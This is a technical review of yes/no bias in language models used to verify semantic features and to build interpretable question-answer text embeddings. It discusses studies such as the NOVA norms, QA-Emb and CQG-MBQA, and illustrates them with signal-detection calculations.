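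Feature verification fills the gaps by asking, for every concept and feature, whether the feature is true of the concept. This takes a lot of work, because the number of questions is the number of concepts times the number of features. In three studies, a research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and its collaborators gave these questions to language models. Each time, the tables gained many 1s. We would expect this from a knowledgeable model, but also from one that leans toward "yes".

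### GPT-3 on reptiles and tools

The earliest of these studies, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-3 and 30 concepts. Half were reptiles and amphibians, such as the alligator and the toad, and half were tools, such as the hammer and the vacuum cleaner. GPT-3 listed features for each concept five times. The researchers split phrases with modifiers in two, so "has a long neck" became "has neck" and "has long neck", and ended up with 580 features.

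They then asked GPT-3 about all 17,400 pairs with prompts such as "In one word, Yes/No: Are alligators ectothermic?" The number of 1s in the table rose from 786 (4.5% of the cells) to 7,845 (45%). The average concept now had 262 features, up from 26.

The study didn't check these answers one by one against human judgments, so it gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate, but it seems unlikely that all 7,845 were right. A feature that belongs only to reptiles or only to tools can be true of at most 15 concepts, and the average feature got a "yes" for 13.5. Some features, such as "can inject venom" or "can mulch", apply to very few concepts even within their own group, so many others would have to apply to nearly a whole group, or to both groups, to bring the average up to 13.5. Splitting the phrases explains a little of the high average, since more things have a neck than a long neck. If 30% of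 the concept-feature pairs were true and GPT-3 said "yes" to 90% of those, its false-alarm rate would have been about 26%.

In *Human-machine cooperation for semantic feature listing*, Mukherjee, Suresh and Rogers (2023) report that GPT-3 made errors in both directions, denying that alligators are green but agreeing that they can be used to suck up dust. Feature verification produces many absurd-sounding questions like the second because it checks every feature against every concept, including features of vacuum cleaners against reptiles.

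Even so, the vectors resembled human ones. The researchers measured how similar the concepts were in three ways, for people and for GPT-3: from the features, from choices about which of two words is closer in meaning to a third (triplets), and from ratings of pairs on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much of the variation in the human distances each GPT-3 method captured:

| GPT-3 method | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
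|---|---|---|---|
| Verified features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

The verified features had the best overall fit, although GPT-3's triplets were slightly closer to the human triplets. GPT-3's raw lists fitted less well than the verified features, so the added "yes" answers must have contained real knowledge.

The concept vectors could still have contained a lot of bias. The statistic used here, a squared Procrustes correlation, rescales one set of distances to fit the other, so if false "yes" answers bring all the concepts closer together by a similar amount, the fit hardly changes. The concepts also fall into two very different groups, reptiles and tools, and any vectors that separate the two will reproduce much of the human pattern.

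### FLAN-T5 leans toward "no"

Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers (2023), in *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5*, did compare individual answers. FLAN-T5 XXL is an open Google model with 11 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. The human data came from the University of Leuven in Belgium, where four raters had judged 129 animals on the features listed for animals and 166 artifacts on the features listed for artifacts. FLAN-T5 answered "True" or "False" for every pairing of the 295 concepts with the 2,026 features, a total of 597,670 questions.

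Its hit rate of 0.76 and false-alarm rate of 0.10, both rounded, give a criterion (c) of about +0.29, a lean toward "no". However, nearly half the questions asked whether an animal had an artifact's feature or the reverse, such as whether a tiger has wheels. The raters had never judged those pairs, which were apparently counted as false. Most are easy to reject, so they probably lowered the false-alarm rate and made the lean look stronger.

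The results within each group are more informative. The main analysis counted a feature as true only if all four raters had accepted it, so a feature accepted by three of them counted as false. An appendix repeats the analysis with looser standards. The criterion in the last column is calculated from the published rates:

| Pairs counted as true | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c |
|---|---|---|---|
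| Animals, all four raters accept | 0.70 | 0.19 | +0.18 |
| Animals, at least one accepts | 0.48 | 0.13 | +0.59 |
| Artifacts, all four raters accept | 0.81 | 0.11 | +0.17 |
| Artifacts, at least one accepts | 0.51 | 0.05 | +0.81 |

The lean is toward "no" in every row and at the two standards in between. Its size depends heavily on how many raters are needed for a feature to count as true.

Mukherjee and colleagues used the same model and norms, and they describe the model's table as full of false positives. Both descriptions can be right if few features are true. If a tenth of the animal features were true, the rates in the first row would mean that about seven in ten of FLAN-T5's "true" answers were wrong, despite the positive criterion.

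Their remedy was to use the regularities in human norms. Features tend to come in groups, so an animal with feathers probably also has a beak. The method works as follows:

1. Take a table of human norms and reduce it to about ten underlying dimensions (with a singular value decomposition).
2. Ask FLAN-T5 about every feature of a new concept.
3. Find the position on those dimensions that best fits the model's answers.
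4. Read the concept's features off that position.

A "true" answer that doesn't fit the rest of the pattern tends to disappear, and a missing feature that does fit can be filled in. This improved d′ (how well the answers separate true from false features) for both animals and artifacts, but much more for animals. It still helped when the researchers withheld 70% of the human data. However, an unusual but true feature may look like an error.

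### Bland features and negated features

An appendix to the FLAN-T5 study lists the features on which the model and the raters disagreed most. Many of the model's unexpected "true" answers are for properties that apply to almost anything, such as "can become dirty", "exists in different sizes" and "constitutes a whole". The norms have a 0 for whether a dog can become dirty, which is plainly wrong if a 0 means the property is false.

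The Leuven raters were asked whether a feature characterizes a thing, whereas FLAN-T5 was asked whether the feature is true of it, so the raters may have applied a stricter standard. Dogs get dirty, for example, but getting dirty hardly characterizes them. Part of the measured false-alarm rate may therefore reflect the difference in wording.

Some of the misses are real errors, such as denying that a horse has eyes. But Suresh and colleagues also count it as a failure when FLAN-T5 correctly denied that a rooster lays eggs, a question all four raters got wrong.

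Twelve of the 80 listed features contain a negation. For two of these, "is not poisonous" and "is not a pet", the raters tended to accept the feature and FLAN-T5 to reject it when the concept was an animal, and the reverse when it was an artifact. Neither overlooking the "not" nor a fixed preference for "true" or "false" can explain both results. A model that read "is not poisonous" as "is poisonous" would reject it for most animals, as FLAN-T5 seems to have done, but it would also reject it for artifacts such as a hammer, and FLAN-T5 tended to accept it for artifacts.

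Negated features can inflate the cosine similarity between concepts even when the answers are correct. For example, the Leuven norms include "Doesn't have 1000 paws", which is true of practically everything and so doesn't help distinguish concepts. It would be safer to ask the positive question and keep its answer, since "Is it poisonous?" separates the same things as "Isn't poisonous".

Bland features can still be useful. People rarely list having DNA as a feature of a tiger, but it connects tigers to every other living thing and separates them from every tool. To find out whether such features matter, Suresh and colleagues tested how well the vectors predicted people's choices in triplets, each made up of a target word and two options. The human norms predicted choices better when both options were close to the target, while FLAN-T5's answers did better when both were distant. For comparisons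 between animals and artifacts, FLAN-T5's advantage was partly due to the raters never having judged features across the two groups. But FLAN-T5 also did better when both options were in the target's group but in different categories from the target, even though the raters had judged every feature there. Combining the human norms with FLAN-T5's answers gave the best results overall.

### Rechecking only the "yes" answers

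In the much larger 2025 study, fifty people listed features for 786 objects. The researchers merged near-duplicate features and kept a random sample of about 8,200, which left 6,436,554 object-feature pairs to check. The finished table is called NOVA.

To choose a model, Suresh and colleagues had 556 people judge 10,545 of the pairs, with at least five judgments for each. People disagreed on about 40% of them, so the researchers tested the models only on the 6,122 pairs with unanimous answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best when given two worked examples, and FLAN-T5 XXL did best among the open models.

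The study attributes FLAN-T5's lower d′ to a tendency to answer "true", which raised both its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. But response bias alone wouldn't lower d′, so FLAN-T5 must also have been somewhat worse at telling true features from false ones. This tendency doesn't necessarily contradict the bias toward "no" in the earlier study. FLAN-T5 answered "true" for only 8.3% of the pairs in the full table, and a model can answer "true" more readily than GPT-4o and still have a positive criterion (a bias toward "no").

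GPT-4o was too expensive to run on 6.4 million pairs, so the researchers ran FLAN-T5 on all of them and used GPT-4o only on the 534,010 that FLAN-T5 had labeled true. A feature went into the table only if both models labeled it true. Using both models worked better than GPT-4o alone on the human-judged pairs, whichever open model did the first pass.

The recheck can remove false alarms, but it can't recover misses, because GPT-4o never sees the pairs that FLAN-T5 rejected. It can even add misses by rejecting a true feature. The following example uses the rates from the earlier FLAN-T5 study for the first model and assumes that the second accepts 95% of the true features it sees and 10% of the false ones:

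| Per 1,000 pairs, of which 100 are true | First model alone | After the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| True features accepted | 76 | 72 |
| True features missed | 24 | 28 |
| False features accepted | 90 | 9 |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| c | +0.29 | +0.87 |

The combined answers separate true from false features much better, but they also lean further toward "no". This shift is worthwhile when most features are false, because false alarms initially outnumbered misses by almost four to one.

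The first model should lean toward "yes", because the second can correct false alarms but can't recover misses. FLAN-T5's readiness to say "true" was therefore an advantage here, provided that the list of "true" answers stayed short enough for GPT-4o to check. A researcher worried about misses could also send GPT-4o a random sample of the rejected pairs. This would give an estimate of how many true features were missing, though it would not repair the table.

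The recheck also depends on the two models making different mistakes, because it can't correct a feature that both wrongly consider true. GPT-4o answered the same question in the same wording, and reversing the question might have caught more of the errors that come from the wording.

### How many of the 700 features are true?

In the human table, concepts have about 20 features on average, and 78% of the features belong to just one concept. In NOVA, concepts have about 700 features, and only 5% belong to just one concept. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may account for some of the increase, but cite a d′ above 3 on the unanimous pairs and conclude that people's knowledge of concepts is richer than earlier norms suggested.

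A d′ of 3 is high, but it can't tell us how many of the 700 features are true, because that also depends on the criterion. Each percentage point of false alarms adds up to 80 false features to every concept, four times as many as people listed. The table shows two cases that both have a d′ of 3 and produce 700 features per concept:

| | Neutral (c = 0) | Strict (c = +0.83) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.93 | 0.75 |
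| False-alarm rate | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| True features accepted, per concept | 165 | 626 |
| False features accepted, per concept | 535 | 74 |

Three quarters of the features would be false with a neutral criterion, but only a tenth with a strict one. A one-sided recheck makes answers stricter, so the true share is probably closer to a tenth. But the d′ comes from pairs on which everyone agreed, and the models' answers on the remaining 40% are probably less reliable.

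The published counts are also hard to reconcile. FLAN-T5's 534,010 "true" answers work out to 679 per concept, or 699 with the 20 features that people listed. If the final table averages about 700, GPT-4o rejected almost nothing. Yet the recheck clearly improved the results on the human-judged pairs, so GPT-4o must have rejected a fair number of answers there. The 700 may be a count from before the recheck, or the 534,010 a count from after it. Until that is clear, the density of the final table is weak evidence of how well the recheck worked.

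The other evidence for NOVA comes from human judgments of similarity. The researchers picked 1,424 triplets on which NOVA and the human norms produced opposite results. For example, an accordion is closer to a flute than to a geyser in NOVA, but closer to the geyser in the human norms. Thirty-one people judged the triplets, and the majority agreed with NOVA on 86.2% of them. FastText, an older method that derives vectors from the contexts in which words appear, matched people's judgments on 60.4%.

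This is strong evidence that the added features carry information about similarity, but weaker evidence that NOVA is accurate in general, because the researchers chose the triplets with the largest disagreements. A table with 20 features per concept can be badly wrong on those triplets. Two concepts may share no listed features, and a single coincidental match can then place an accordion close to a geyser.

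The result also does not show that individual entries are correct. Scattered false "yes" answers partly average out over 8,200 features, so a vector can rank similarities well and still contain many errors. That may be good enough for predicting which things people find alike. But a table in which even a tenth of the 1s are false is a poor reference for looking up individual facts, such as whether a cello has a long neck.

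Density is therefore not a fault in itself, since people do agree that ducks and beer bottles have long necks, and a table that leaves this out is incomplete. But a dense table loses what the short lists showed about how readily people think of each feature. Giraffes and ducks both get a 1 for having a long neck, although many people think of it first for a giraffe and only as an afterthought for a duck. Recording how many people listed each feature alongside the verified answers would preserve this difference.

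### When is a property true of a kind?

Some of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguous questions. "Are dogs brown?" has no obvious answer, since only some dogs are. The human judges for NOVA had instructions to accept properties that are sometimes true, with "brown" for "dog" as an example, but the prompt for the models didn't mention this. A model that rejected "brown" would have seemed biased toward "no" when it was only applying a stricter standard.

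Linguists call statements such as "Lions have manes" generics. People accept this one but reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, tested whether twelve models make such judgments in the same way as people. Their starting point was a formula fitted to earlier human ratings:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

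A is how acceptable the statement is, from −3 to +3. P is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the property points to that kind rather than to similar ones, from −3 to +3. Suppose P is 50 for both statements about lions. A mane points strongly to a lion, so C might be +3, which gives A = +2.2. Being male hardly points to a lion, so C might be −3, which gives A = −1.8.

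The models combined the two factors much as people do, though less clearly. They also preferred properties that are characteristic of the kind. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, even though most Canadians are. But whether the model judged the statement factually true mattered most. When the smaller models explained why they rejected a statement, they often said that it overgeneralized.

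These were ratings of statements, so they don't measure yes-bias directly. But they suggest that a question such as "Do lions have manes?" mixes several judgments, and that a "no" may be an objection to the generalization. Calibration would treat such answers as part of the model's bias toward one answer. A clearer remedy is to state the standard in the question, for example by asking whether most lions have manes or whether at least some do. Human judges should then get the same wording.

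Newer work has also measured concepts without asking for "yes" or "no". *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected about 35,000 triplet choices from each of 77 models on 128 objects and compared the resulting vectors with human ones. This avoids a preference for either word, but the dimensions don't correspond to specific questions, so a person can't tell directly what each entry means.

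*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) keeps the features human-readable. It compares the probabilities a model gives to two opposed sentences, such as "The cucumber is cool" and "The cucumber is warm", and checks the results against norms in which 30 people listed features for each concept. The human scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the models' scores were more evenly spread. The method worked less well for some pairs of features, including warm and cool, where even people would struggle to rank many of the concepts. It also needs an opposite for every feature, and it always rates one of the two as more likely, even for a hammer, which has neither a long neck nor a short one.

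## Text embeddings built from yes/no answers

A question-answer embedding represents a text as a vector in which each entry is a language model's answer to one yes/no question about the text. A language model usually writes the questions too, because ordinary texts don't come with the human-written feature lists that researchers can use to build concept vectors. With thousands of questions and sometimes millions of texts, people can check only a tiny sample of the answers, so a bias toward "yes" is easy to miss.

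### Predicting brain activity

Benara, Singh and colleagues developed one such method, QA-Emb, in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*. They used it to predict the brain activity of three people who had each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes yes/no questions, such as "Does the sentence include dialogue?" Six different prompts produced 674 questions.
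2. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, answer every question about the last ten words the listener heard, and do so again at each new word.
3. Each "yes" becomes a 1 and each "no" a 0, and the method averages the answers from the different models and prompts.
4. A linear regression predicts brain activity from these numbers.

The predictions correlated with the measured activity at 0.116 on average. This was 26% better than an older interpretable method with 985 features and 7% worse than the best vectors taken from inside a LLaMA model. A procedure for removing unhelpful questions cut the list from 674 to 29. For one listener, those 29 questions still did slightly better than the older method (0.122 against 0.118).

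This success is weak evidence that the answers are right. A regression's intercept absorbs any constant bias toward yes or no, and scattered errors also seem to do little harm here. To save computing time, Benara and colleagues trained a small model to imitate LLaMA-3's answers. Its answers differed from LLaMA-3's 11.5% of the time, but the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111, because each prediction uses many questions and many stretches of text.

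Singh, Antonello and colleagues later reduced the approach to 35 questions in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (2025). A critique in *Open reviews* (2026) accepts that the answers predict brain scans about as well as a language model's own vectors, but notes that the better predictor varies by listener. It also points out that replacing the 35 answers with mixtures of them would give equally good predictions with entirely different weights. A good prediction therefore doesn't confirm that each entry means what its question asks.

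### "Is the input about math research?"

Benara and colleagues also tested the answers directly, on 54 datasets, each with a yes/no question and correct labels. The models were fairly accurate on average. They did worst on "Is the input about math research?", where they answered "yes" for most texts and scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This apparent strong yes-bias may instead come from a broad reading of the question. The texts for which the correct answer was "no" came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and usually contained numbers, mathematical notation and statistics. A model that takes "about math research" to mean "research that uses mathematics" would say "yes" to nearly all of them, even if it had no bias toward "yes".

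The choice of negative texts can change the measured lean completely. Suppose a model says "yes" to 98% of mathematics papers, 90% of papers in neighbouring fields and 2% of recipes. These rates are invented, but they reproduce the pattern:

| Texts that deserve a "no" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in neighbouring fields | 0.98 | 0.90 | 54% | 0.8 | −1.7 |
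| Recipes | 0.98 | 0.02 | 98% | 4.1 | 0 |

With neighbouring fields as the negatives, the model seems ignorant and heavily biased toward "yes". With recipes, the same model seems knowledgeable and unbiased.

A strong general preference for "yes" should also have lowered accuracy on the other datasets, so the loose reading is the more likely explanation. But a model with such a preference can still answer easy questions correctly, so accuracy alone can't rule it out. Asking whether a chemistry paper is about something other than math research would help distinguish the two explanations, since a model that interprets "math research" loosely would answer "no" and a model that favours "yes" would answer "yes".

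The 54 datasets include some natural opposites, such as one on whether a text is grammatical and one on whether it is ungrammatical. Asking both questions about the same texts would be a simple way to test for yes-bias.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the model gives chemistry papers nearly the same scores as mathematics papers, a higher cut-off will reject both. A more precise question, such as whether the text reports new results in mathematics itself, is more likely to separate them. The model's loose reading of the question may be harmless for measuring similarity, because papers in mathematics and chemistry do have something in common. It mainly misleads people who look up the entry and rely on its label.

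These datasets are also harder than the brain experiment's ten-word podcast excerpts. Their texts average more than 50 words, and some have over 1,000.

### Averaging, pruning and weighting

QA-Emb has no step designed to remove a lean, but three of its design choices can reduce the effects of one.

Averaging the answers of several models and prompts helped a little. With all 674 questions, the average correlation with brain activity was 0.116 for the combined answers, compared with 0.105 to 0.114 for the individual models and prompts. Averaging partly cancels biases that run in opposite directions, but it doesn't remove a bias that the models share. If three models each say "yes" to 30% of the texts that lack a property, the average entry for those texts is still 0.3, although the entries vary less around it. In the example from the section on distances, a single answerer gave texts with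 identical true answers a centred similarity of 0.19. Averaging three such answerers would raise it to 0.41 if their errors were independent.

Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, provide evidence of a lean that survives averaging. Four models rated how strongly each of 65 properties applies to a word, on a scale from 0 to 6. The averaged ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.77, better than any single model (0.61 to 0.74). In a second test with 921 participants, however, the models' average was below the human average in every condition:

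| Condition | People | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence written to weaken the property | 2.67 | 1.58 |
| Word alone | 3.23 | 2.18 |
| Sentence written to strengthen the property | 4.23 | 3.54 |

For words alone, the gap of 1.05 accounts for about two fifths of the mean squared error (1.05² = 1.10, out of 2.59). Such a gap does not affect a correlation. Careless raters would pull the human average toward 3, the middle of the scale, which might explain part of the gap in the first row but not in the other two, where the human average is above 3. These are ratings, so the lean is toward low numbers rather than the word "no", but averaging would treat a shared yes-bias the same way.

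The pruning procedure cut 674 questions to 29 by removing whole questions. Keeping a question that always gets a "yes" would not help, because its answers add nothing beyond the intercept. The procedure can still keep near-duplicates, and the final list includes both a question about whether the sentence mentions a specific place and one about whether it references a specific place. All 29 questions ask whether something is present, so the list has no reversed question that could reveal a yes-bias.

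In a test on grouping texts, Benara and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the relevant questions for each dataset from a set of 100 on four subjects. It chose about 26 on average. The clustering score, the average distance between texts in different groups minus the average distance between texts within the same group, rose from 0.095 to 0.191.

Part of this increase comes from how Euclidean distance works. Suppose two texts from different groups differ on 12 relevant questions, two texts from the same group differ on 9, and each pair also differs on 30 irrelevant questions. The score is √42 − √39, or 0.24. Without the irrelevant questions, it is √12 − √9, or 0.46, although no answer has become more accurate. Scattered false "yes" answers to irrelevant questions lower the score in this way, and pruning removes them along with the questions. But GPT-4 chose questions by relevance, so a relevant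 question with many false "yes" answers would have stayed.

For document search, the method learns a weight for each of 2,000 questions and multiplies each answer by its question's weight. Training rewards similarity between a query and its correct document and penalises similarity between the query and other documents. A question that gets a "yes" for every text makes all documents look similar, so training should push its weight toward zero.

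The weights can be positive or negative, but the description suggests that the same weight multiplies the query's answer and the document's answer. If so, the sign cancels out (−2 × −2 = 4) and only the weight's size matters. A weight could then reduce or remove a biased question's influence, but it couldn't change a false "yes" to a "no". The published results don't separate the effect of the weights from that of the questions. Together they scored 0.45 on a measure of how high the correct document ranks, compared with 0.37 for simple word matching and 0.77 for BM25, a standard word-based search method.

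### Questions that pick out one group of texts

Sun and colleagues argue in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* that many QA-Emb-style questions are too generic and nearly always get a "yes". Their alternative, CQG-MBQA, generates questions whose answer should be "yes" for one group of texts and "no" for the others.

Sun and colleagues first sorted 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters with similar content. For each cluster, they gave GPT-4o-mini 6 texts from the cluster, 18 from neighbouring clusters and 18 from elsewhere. They asked it to write ten questions whose answer was "yes" for all of the first 6 texts and "no" for all the others. Their example is finding a question that separates whales and dolphins from sharks, giraffes and eagles. The answer to "Does it live in water?" is also "yes" for sharks, and the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is also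 "yes" for giraffes. A question about echolocation picks out only whales and dolphins.

CQG-MBQA contrasts different texts, whereas a question pair contrasts two wordings of a question about the same text. CQG-MBQA doesn't include the opposite question, whether a whale lacks echolocation, so a "yes" to whether it has echolocation could reflect either a fact about whales or the model's bias toward answering "yes".

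To select the best questions, a model answers each one for ten new texts, five from the cluster and five from outside it:

quality = share of "yes" inside the cluster − share of "yes" outside it

A question that always gets a "yes" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always gets a "no" also scores 0. The method keeps up to four questions per cluster and removes near-duplicates, leaving 9,614 questions.

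The formula has the same form as H − F, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, but it uses cluster membership in place of the correct answer. "Is it a mammal?" therefore loses points for a correct "yes" about a giraffe outside the cluster. Questions score well if they separate the clusters, whether or not the model answers them accurately.

The score H − F is not very sensitive to a moderate lean toward "yes" or "no". For an answerer with a d′ of 2, it is 0.68 with a neutral criterion and 0.62 with a criterion of −0.5 or +0.5. With five texts on each side, the score moves in steps of 0.2, so a difference of 0.06 is too small to show up. The score catches questions that get a "yes" for every text, but it misses a model that says "yes" only somewhat too often.

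Some bland questions also get through. In *QIME*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave CQG-MBQA a note about a lung cancer patient with chest pain. One of its three highest-scoring questions was "Is the article devoid of promoting extreme diets or quick fixes?" The answer is correctly "yes", as it would be for almost any text. Perhaps the question was written for a cluster of sober health articles that had diet advertisements in neighbouring clusters. If it got a "no" for all three neighbouring texts and a "yes" for the two from elsewhere, its quality would be 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, even though the answer is "yes" for nearly every text outside the neighbouring clusters.

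Sun and colleagues found that the new questions still worked much better than about 10,700 questions written in the QA-Emb style, with the same kind of model answering both sets. On pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, the rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.78. The average number of questions answered "yes" for both sentences fell from 1,467 to 449. Sun and colleagues call this number the cognitive load, because a reader has to go through those questions to see why two texts count as similar.

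A low cognitive load doesn't mean that the answers are accurate, because the load falls whether the "yes" answers that disappear are false or true. A model that always answers "no" has a load of zero.

### A classifier that says "yes" more often than its teacher

Having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about 8.8 million articles would have cost an estimated $244,551. Sun and colleagues instead collected its answers for 1,000 texts per question and trained a small classifier to predict them, which reduced the cost to $41.

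The classifier agrees with GPT-4o-mini 96% of the time. It reproduces 97% of GPT-4o-mini's "yes" answers, but only 74% of its own "yes" answers match GPT-4o-mini's. These figures imply it says "yes" about 30% more often than GPT-4o-mini, in 15% of cases instead of 12%. Its criterion relative to GPT-4o-mini is still only about −0.1. A small false-alarm rate produces many false "yes" answers when most answers should be "no", as in the background section's example with a 10% base rate.

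The training encourages this. "No" was 7.5 times as common as "yes", so Sun and colleagues gave errors on "yes" examples 7.5 times the weight. A classifier trained this way should reach its cut-off of 0.5 when the actual probability of a "yes" is about 0.12 (odds of 1 to 7.5).

GPT-4o-mini's own share of "yes" answers, 12%, is also puzzling. Half of the 1,000 texts came from the cluster the question was written for, so a question that worked as intended should have got "yes" for about half of them. Even if all the "yes" answers were for texts in the right cluster, the average question would apply to less than a quarter of its cluster. The questions may be too narrow, since GPT-4o-mini wrote them after seeing six texts from clusters that average about 1,400. It also answered up to 20 questions in one prompt, which might have made it lean toward "no". The published counts aren't enough to separate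 these explanations. If GPT-4o-mini did lean toward "no", the classifier trained on its answers would have learned to do the same.

### Where to put the cut-off

Oda and colleagues built on CQG-MBQA and varied the cut-off probability above which an answer counts as "yes". On all three tasks (rating similarity, grouping texts and search), performance was best at a cut-off of about 0.3 and gradually declined above it. The cognitive load, however, kept falling as the cut-off rose, so readers had more shared "yes" answers to inspect at the best cut-off than they would have had at 0.5.

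A cut-off below 0.5 sounds like a deliberate yes-bias, but for rare properties it need not be one. The table extends the earlier example with a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 10%, using 1,000 questions with independent errors. The last two columns compare two texts with the same true answers:

| Cut-off | Share of "yes" | False among the "yes" answers | Centred similarity | Shared "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
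| 0.1 | 23% | 63% | 0.24 | 93 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 40% | 0.32 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 26% | 0.30 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 4% | 15% | 0.23 | 9 |

The best cut-off for comparing texts, 0.3, is more lenient than 0.5 but yields about the true share of "yes" answers. A cut-off of 0.5 yields too few, because the model gives a rare property a probability above 0.5 only when the evidence is strong.

A cut-off of 0.3 doesn't suit someone looking up facts about a single text, because two in five "yes" answers in this example are wrong. Shared "yes" answers are much more reliable, since only about 2 of the 41 are false for both texts. But this depends on the errors being independent. If the model reads "about math research" loosely, it will make the same mistake for two chemistry papers, and the false "yes" will appear in the explanation of why they are similar.

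Oda and colleagues warn that with a very low cut-off, people may read an answer as "no" when the model counts it as "yes". Some of the published examples are doubtful even with a cut-off of 0.5. In one, the model answers "yes" when asked whether the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" is likely to be used in academic settings or coursework. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a study of cocoa and cognition in elderly people gets a "yes" for research on neurological conditions. They present this as a subtle difference between the study and a similar one of blood pressure, but age-related changes in cognition aren't necessarily a neurological condition.

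A cut-off can also be too high. At 0.7, most of the specific questions in Oda and colleagues' experiment got a "no" and carried little information. With equal numbers of questions, general ones did better than specific ones at 0.7, but there was little difference at 0.3.

A program could also apply different cut-offs to the same scores for the two purposes, comparing texts at 0.3 and showing the reader only the shared answers above 0.7. The shorter list would explain only part of the similarity, but the reader could trust a larger share of it. These cut-offs won't carry over to every model, because training choices such as the weighting in CQG-MBQA change what a score of 0.3 means.

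Oda and colleagues also shorten the list by replacing each specific question with a more general one from a higher level of a hierarchy. They report that, for many pairs of levels, more than two thirds of the specific questions imply their general replacement, so up to a third may not. In the blood pressure example, a question about health or medical conditions becomes one about physical or anatomical concepts. This can introduce new errors, because a reader could see a "yes" to the general question that doesn't follow from the model's answer to the specific one.

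### A fixed number of "yes" answers

The best-performing version of Tang and colleagues' method for medical texts does not use a cut-off. For each text, a program measures how similar the text is to each of 8,855 questions, sets the 256 best matches to 1 and sets the rest to 0. Every text therefore has the same share of "yes" answers, 2.9%, but a question that resembles many texts can still get "yes" too often.

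Performance was usually best with 128 or 256 entries set to 1 and levelled off or declined slightly with more. On 100 pairs of biomedical sentences, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.62 when trained classifiers answered the questions and 0.76 when the method chose the 256 best matches instead. A variant that also avoids choosing near-duplicates reached 0.80. Fixing the number of 1s may not explain all of the improvement, because the method also replaced the classifiers with a similarity measure.

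A 1 in such a vector no longer means the answer is "yes". For the lung cancer patient, the three best matches include a question about a bacterial infection of the heart valves or heart tissue. The note mentions chest pain and rules out a blocked artery but reports no infection, so the answer is "no" even though the question is close to the text in subject. Tang and colleagues present these matches as more precise than the bland questions from CQG-MBQA, but this is true only of their topics, not their answers.

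Fixing the number of entries at 256 also hides real differences in how much texts contain. A one-line note gets as many entries as a long case history, and a case history with 400 true properties loses at least 144 of them.

### Calibration and reversed questions

None of these methods estimates and subtracts the bias toward yes or no in its answers, and none pairs each question with its reversal. There seems to be no published test of either correction in a question-answer embedding.

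The closest example comes from research on adjectives rather than embeddings. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (2024) asks models what a listener would conclude from a friend's remark, such as whether the friend uses a weaker adjective to deny a stronger one. To cancel a preference for "yes" or "no", the researchers used Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration, which adjusts the scores so that an empty prompt gives "yes" a probability of 0.5.

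Applying this method to text embeddings would introduce a new bias. If the text is "N/A", the correct answer to "Does the text mention time?" is "no", so an unbiased model should give "yes" a low probability. Raising that probability to 0.5 would bias the answers toward "yes". For questions about an absence, such as whether an article lacks diet advice, the correct answer for an empty text is "yes", so the same adjustment would bias the answers toward "no".
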